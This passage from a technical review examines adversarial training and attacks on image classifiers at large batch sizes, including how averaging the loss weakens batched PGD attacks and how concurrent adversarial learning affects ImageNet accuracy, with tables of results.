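| With adversarial weight perturbation | 78.6% | 45.7% | 46.4% |

The method added 8.5 points at the end of training but only one point with early stopping. Most of its benefit therefore came from preventing robust overfitting, and early stopping alone achieved nearly as much in these results. Stutz and colleagues tested the method only at the baseline batch size, so their results do not show whether it would help large batches more than small ones.

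### Attacks computed in large batches

Engineers generate adversarial examples in batches for both training and testing. In *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, Timothy Redgrave and Colton Crum measured how much larger batches weaken the attack. They attacked four naturally trained ImageNet networks with one-step attacks and 32-step PGD, using batches of 1 to 128 images. The largest drop was for PGD with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, which fooled InceptionV3 on 94.54% of images when it attacked them one at a time and on 85.47% in batches of 128. Attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel weakened less. The effect disappeared when they summed the loss over the batch instead of averaging it.

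Averaging should not matter in exact arithmetic. These networks use stored normalization statistics, so each image's loss depends only on that image, and averaging over B images just divides its gradient g by B. An attack that follows the sign of the gradient takes the same step, because sign(g/B) = sign(g). An attack with a Euclidean limit scales the gradient to length 1, which removes the factor too:

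(g/B) / ‖g/B‖ = g / ‖g‖.

A weaker attack must therefore come from rounding or from details of the code. Redgrave and Crum blame vanishing gradients, which is plausible for 16-bit numbers. The smallest positive 16-bit number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A gradient entry of 3 × 10⁻⁶ divided by 128 is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, which rounds to zero, so a sign attack leaves that pixel unchanged. In 32-bit arithmetic the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so dividing by 128 should almost never matter, yet the attacks also weakened in 32-bit arithmetic.

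Many programs add a small constant to ‖g‖ to avoid dividing by zero, which could explain the 32-bit result. Suppose the constant is 10⁻⁸ and a confidently classified image has a gradient of length 10⁻⁶. Attacked alone, the image moves 99% of the intended distance. In a batch of 128, averaging the loss shrinks the gradient's length to 8 × 10⁻⁹, and the image moves only 44% of the distance. Summing the loss instead would fix this. The explanation also fits the smaller effect on sign attacks, which don't divide by a length. But it is a guess about their code, and it does not account for any weakening of sign attacks in 32-bit arithmetic.

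Gowal and colleagues and Stutz and colleagues used sign steps in their training attacks, so averaging the loss is unlikely to have distorted their sweeps. Adversarially trained networks also tend to be less confident than naturally trained ones, which keeps their gradients larger. Redgrave and Crum warn that summing the loss during adversarial training would require retuning settings such as the step size and momentum. That is true if the weight update also uses the sum, but a program can sum the loss for the attack and average it for the update.

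### Adversarial examples as a remedy for the large-batch accuracy gap

Some researchers use adversarial examples to improve clean accuracy at large batch sizes, without aiming for robustness. Yao and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 in 2018. Their follow-up paper combined adversarial training, used to protect against sharp minima, with a batch size that grows during training according to measurements of the Hessian. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *Concurrent Adversarial Learning for Large-Batch Training* that the follow-up's batch size started at 256 and reached 16,000 only in the second half of training.

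Liu and colleagues objected that adversarial training is too slow for this purpose. Even a one-step attack requires computing the gradient with respect to the images before the gradient with respect to the weights. More processors can speed up each computation but cannot run both at once, so even with unlimited hardware, each update takes twice as long as one on unmodified images.

The concurrent method builds adversarial examples for the next batch while the processors update the weights on the current batch, so the attack uses the weights from before that update. Each update trains on clean and adversarial images together, with separate batch-normalization statistics for the two types. At a batch size of 32,000, training took 622 seconds without adversarial examples, 1,191 seconds with ordinary adversarial training and 677 seconds with the concurrent method.

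Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs with the LARS optimizer. The table gives clean accuracy. AutoAugment is a set of strong image transformations chosen by an automatic search.

| Batch size (thousands) | Baseline | AutoAugment | Concurrent adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 77.5% | 77.4% | 78.5% |
| 16 | 76.6% | 77.1% | 77.4% | 78.5% |
| 32 | 76.6% | 76.9% | 77.3% | 78.3% |
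| 64 | 75.3% | 75.6% | 76.2% | 77.3% |
| 96 | 74.3% | 74.3% | 75.3% | 76.2% |

Ordinary adversarial training gave the same accuracy at every batch size, so the outdated weights did not reduce accuracy. At a batch size of 96,000, the combination with AutoAugment passed 75.9%, the accuracy that an industry benchmark for training speed requires.

But the method helps small batches too. It raised accuracy by 0.5 points at a batch size of 1,000 and by 1.0 at 96,000, so the accuracy lost between those sizes shrank only from 2.6 points to 2.1. Part of the gain did not come from adversarial examples, because with the perturbation size set to zero, accuracy at 96,000 was already 74.6%, 0.3 points above the baseline.

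Liu and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy at large batch sizes to sharp minima, but their training accuracies suggest a different cause. Between batch sizes of 16,000 and 96,000, the baseline's training accuracy fell from 81.4% to 78.9% and its test accuracy from 76.6% to 74.3%, so the gap between them stayed at almost five points. The network therefore fitted the training data less well at the largest batch sizes, as Goyal and colleagues had found on ImageNet. At 96,000, a 90-epoch run makes only about 1,200 updates. Adding adversarial examples narrowed the gap to 2.7 points, as a regularizer would, and lowered training accuracy slightly further, to 78.0%.

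The paper also proves that training with outdated weights converges, assuming that the loss curves downwards in every direction as the image changes within the allowed limit. For a ReLU network such as ResNet-50, this assumption is false inside each linear region, where a 2018 theorem by Yao and colleagues shows that the loss curves upwards or not at all. The case for the method therefore rests on the measured accuracies.
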